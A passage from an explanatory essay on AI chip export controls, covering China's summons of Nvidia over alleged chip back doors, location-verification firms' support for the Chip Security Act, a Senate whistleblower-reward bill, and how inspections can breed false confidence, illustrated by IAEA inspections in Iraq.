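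Chip companies fear for their exports, and China gave them some reason to in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its chips and cited American calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. But three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Chip Security Act, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report. They argued that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase chip sales, and acknowledged that they would benefit.

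Some lawmakers would rather pay for information than install more equipment. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected in chip-smuggling cases, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Commerce Department would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Rewarding whistleblowers is much less intrusive than watching every researcher, but the bill would not affect a fund that bought its chips legally.

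Monitoring can also create false confidence. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a state has a secret project, and a 90% chance that any such project would be at an undeclared site. Inspectors visit every declared site, would certainly recognise a secret project at any of them, and find nothing. The chance that the state has a secret project falls only to about 9%, but a minister who reads that inspectors found no violations may well think it is almost zero.

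Something like this happened in Iraq. Before the Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre and reported no violations, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret nuclear weapons programme in other buildings at the same site. In 1997 the agency adopted a protocol that gives its inspectors wider access, including to some undeclared places. States can choose whether to sign it.
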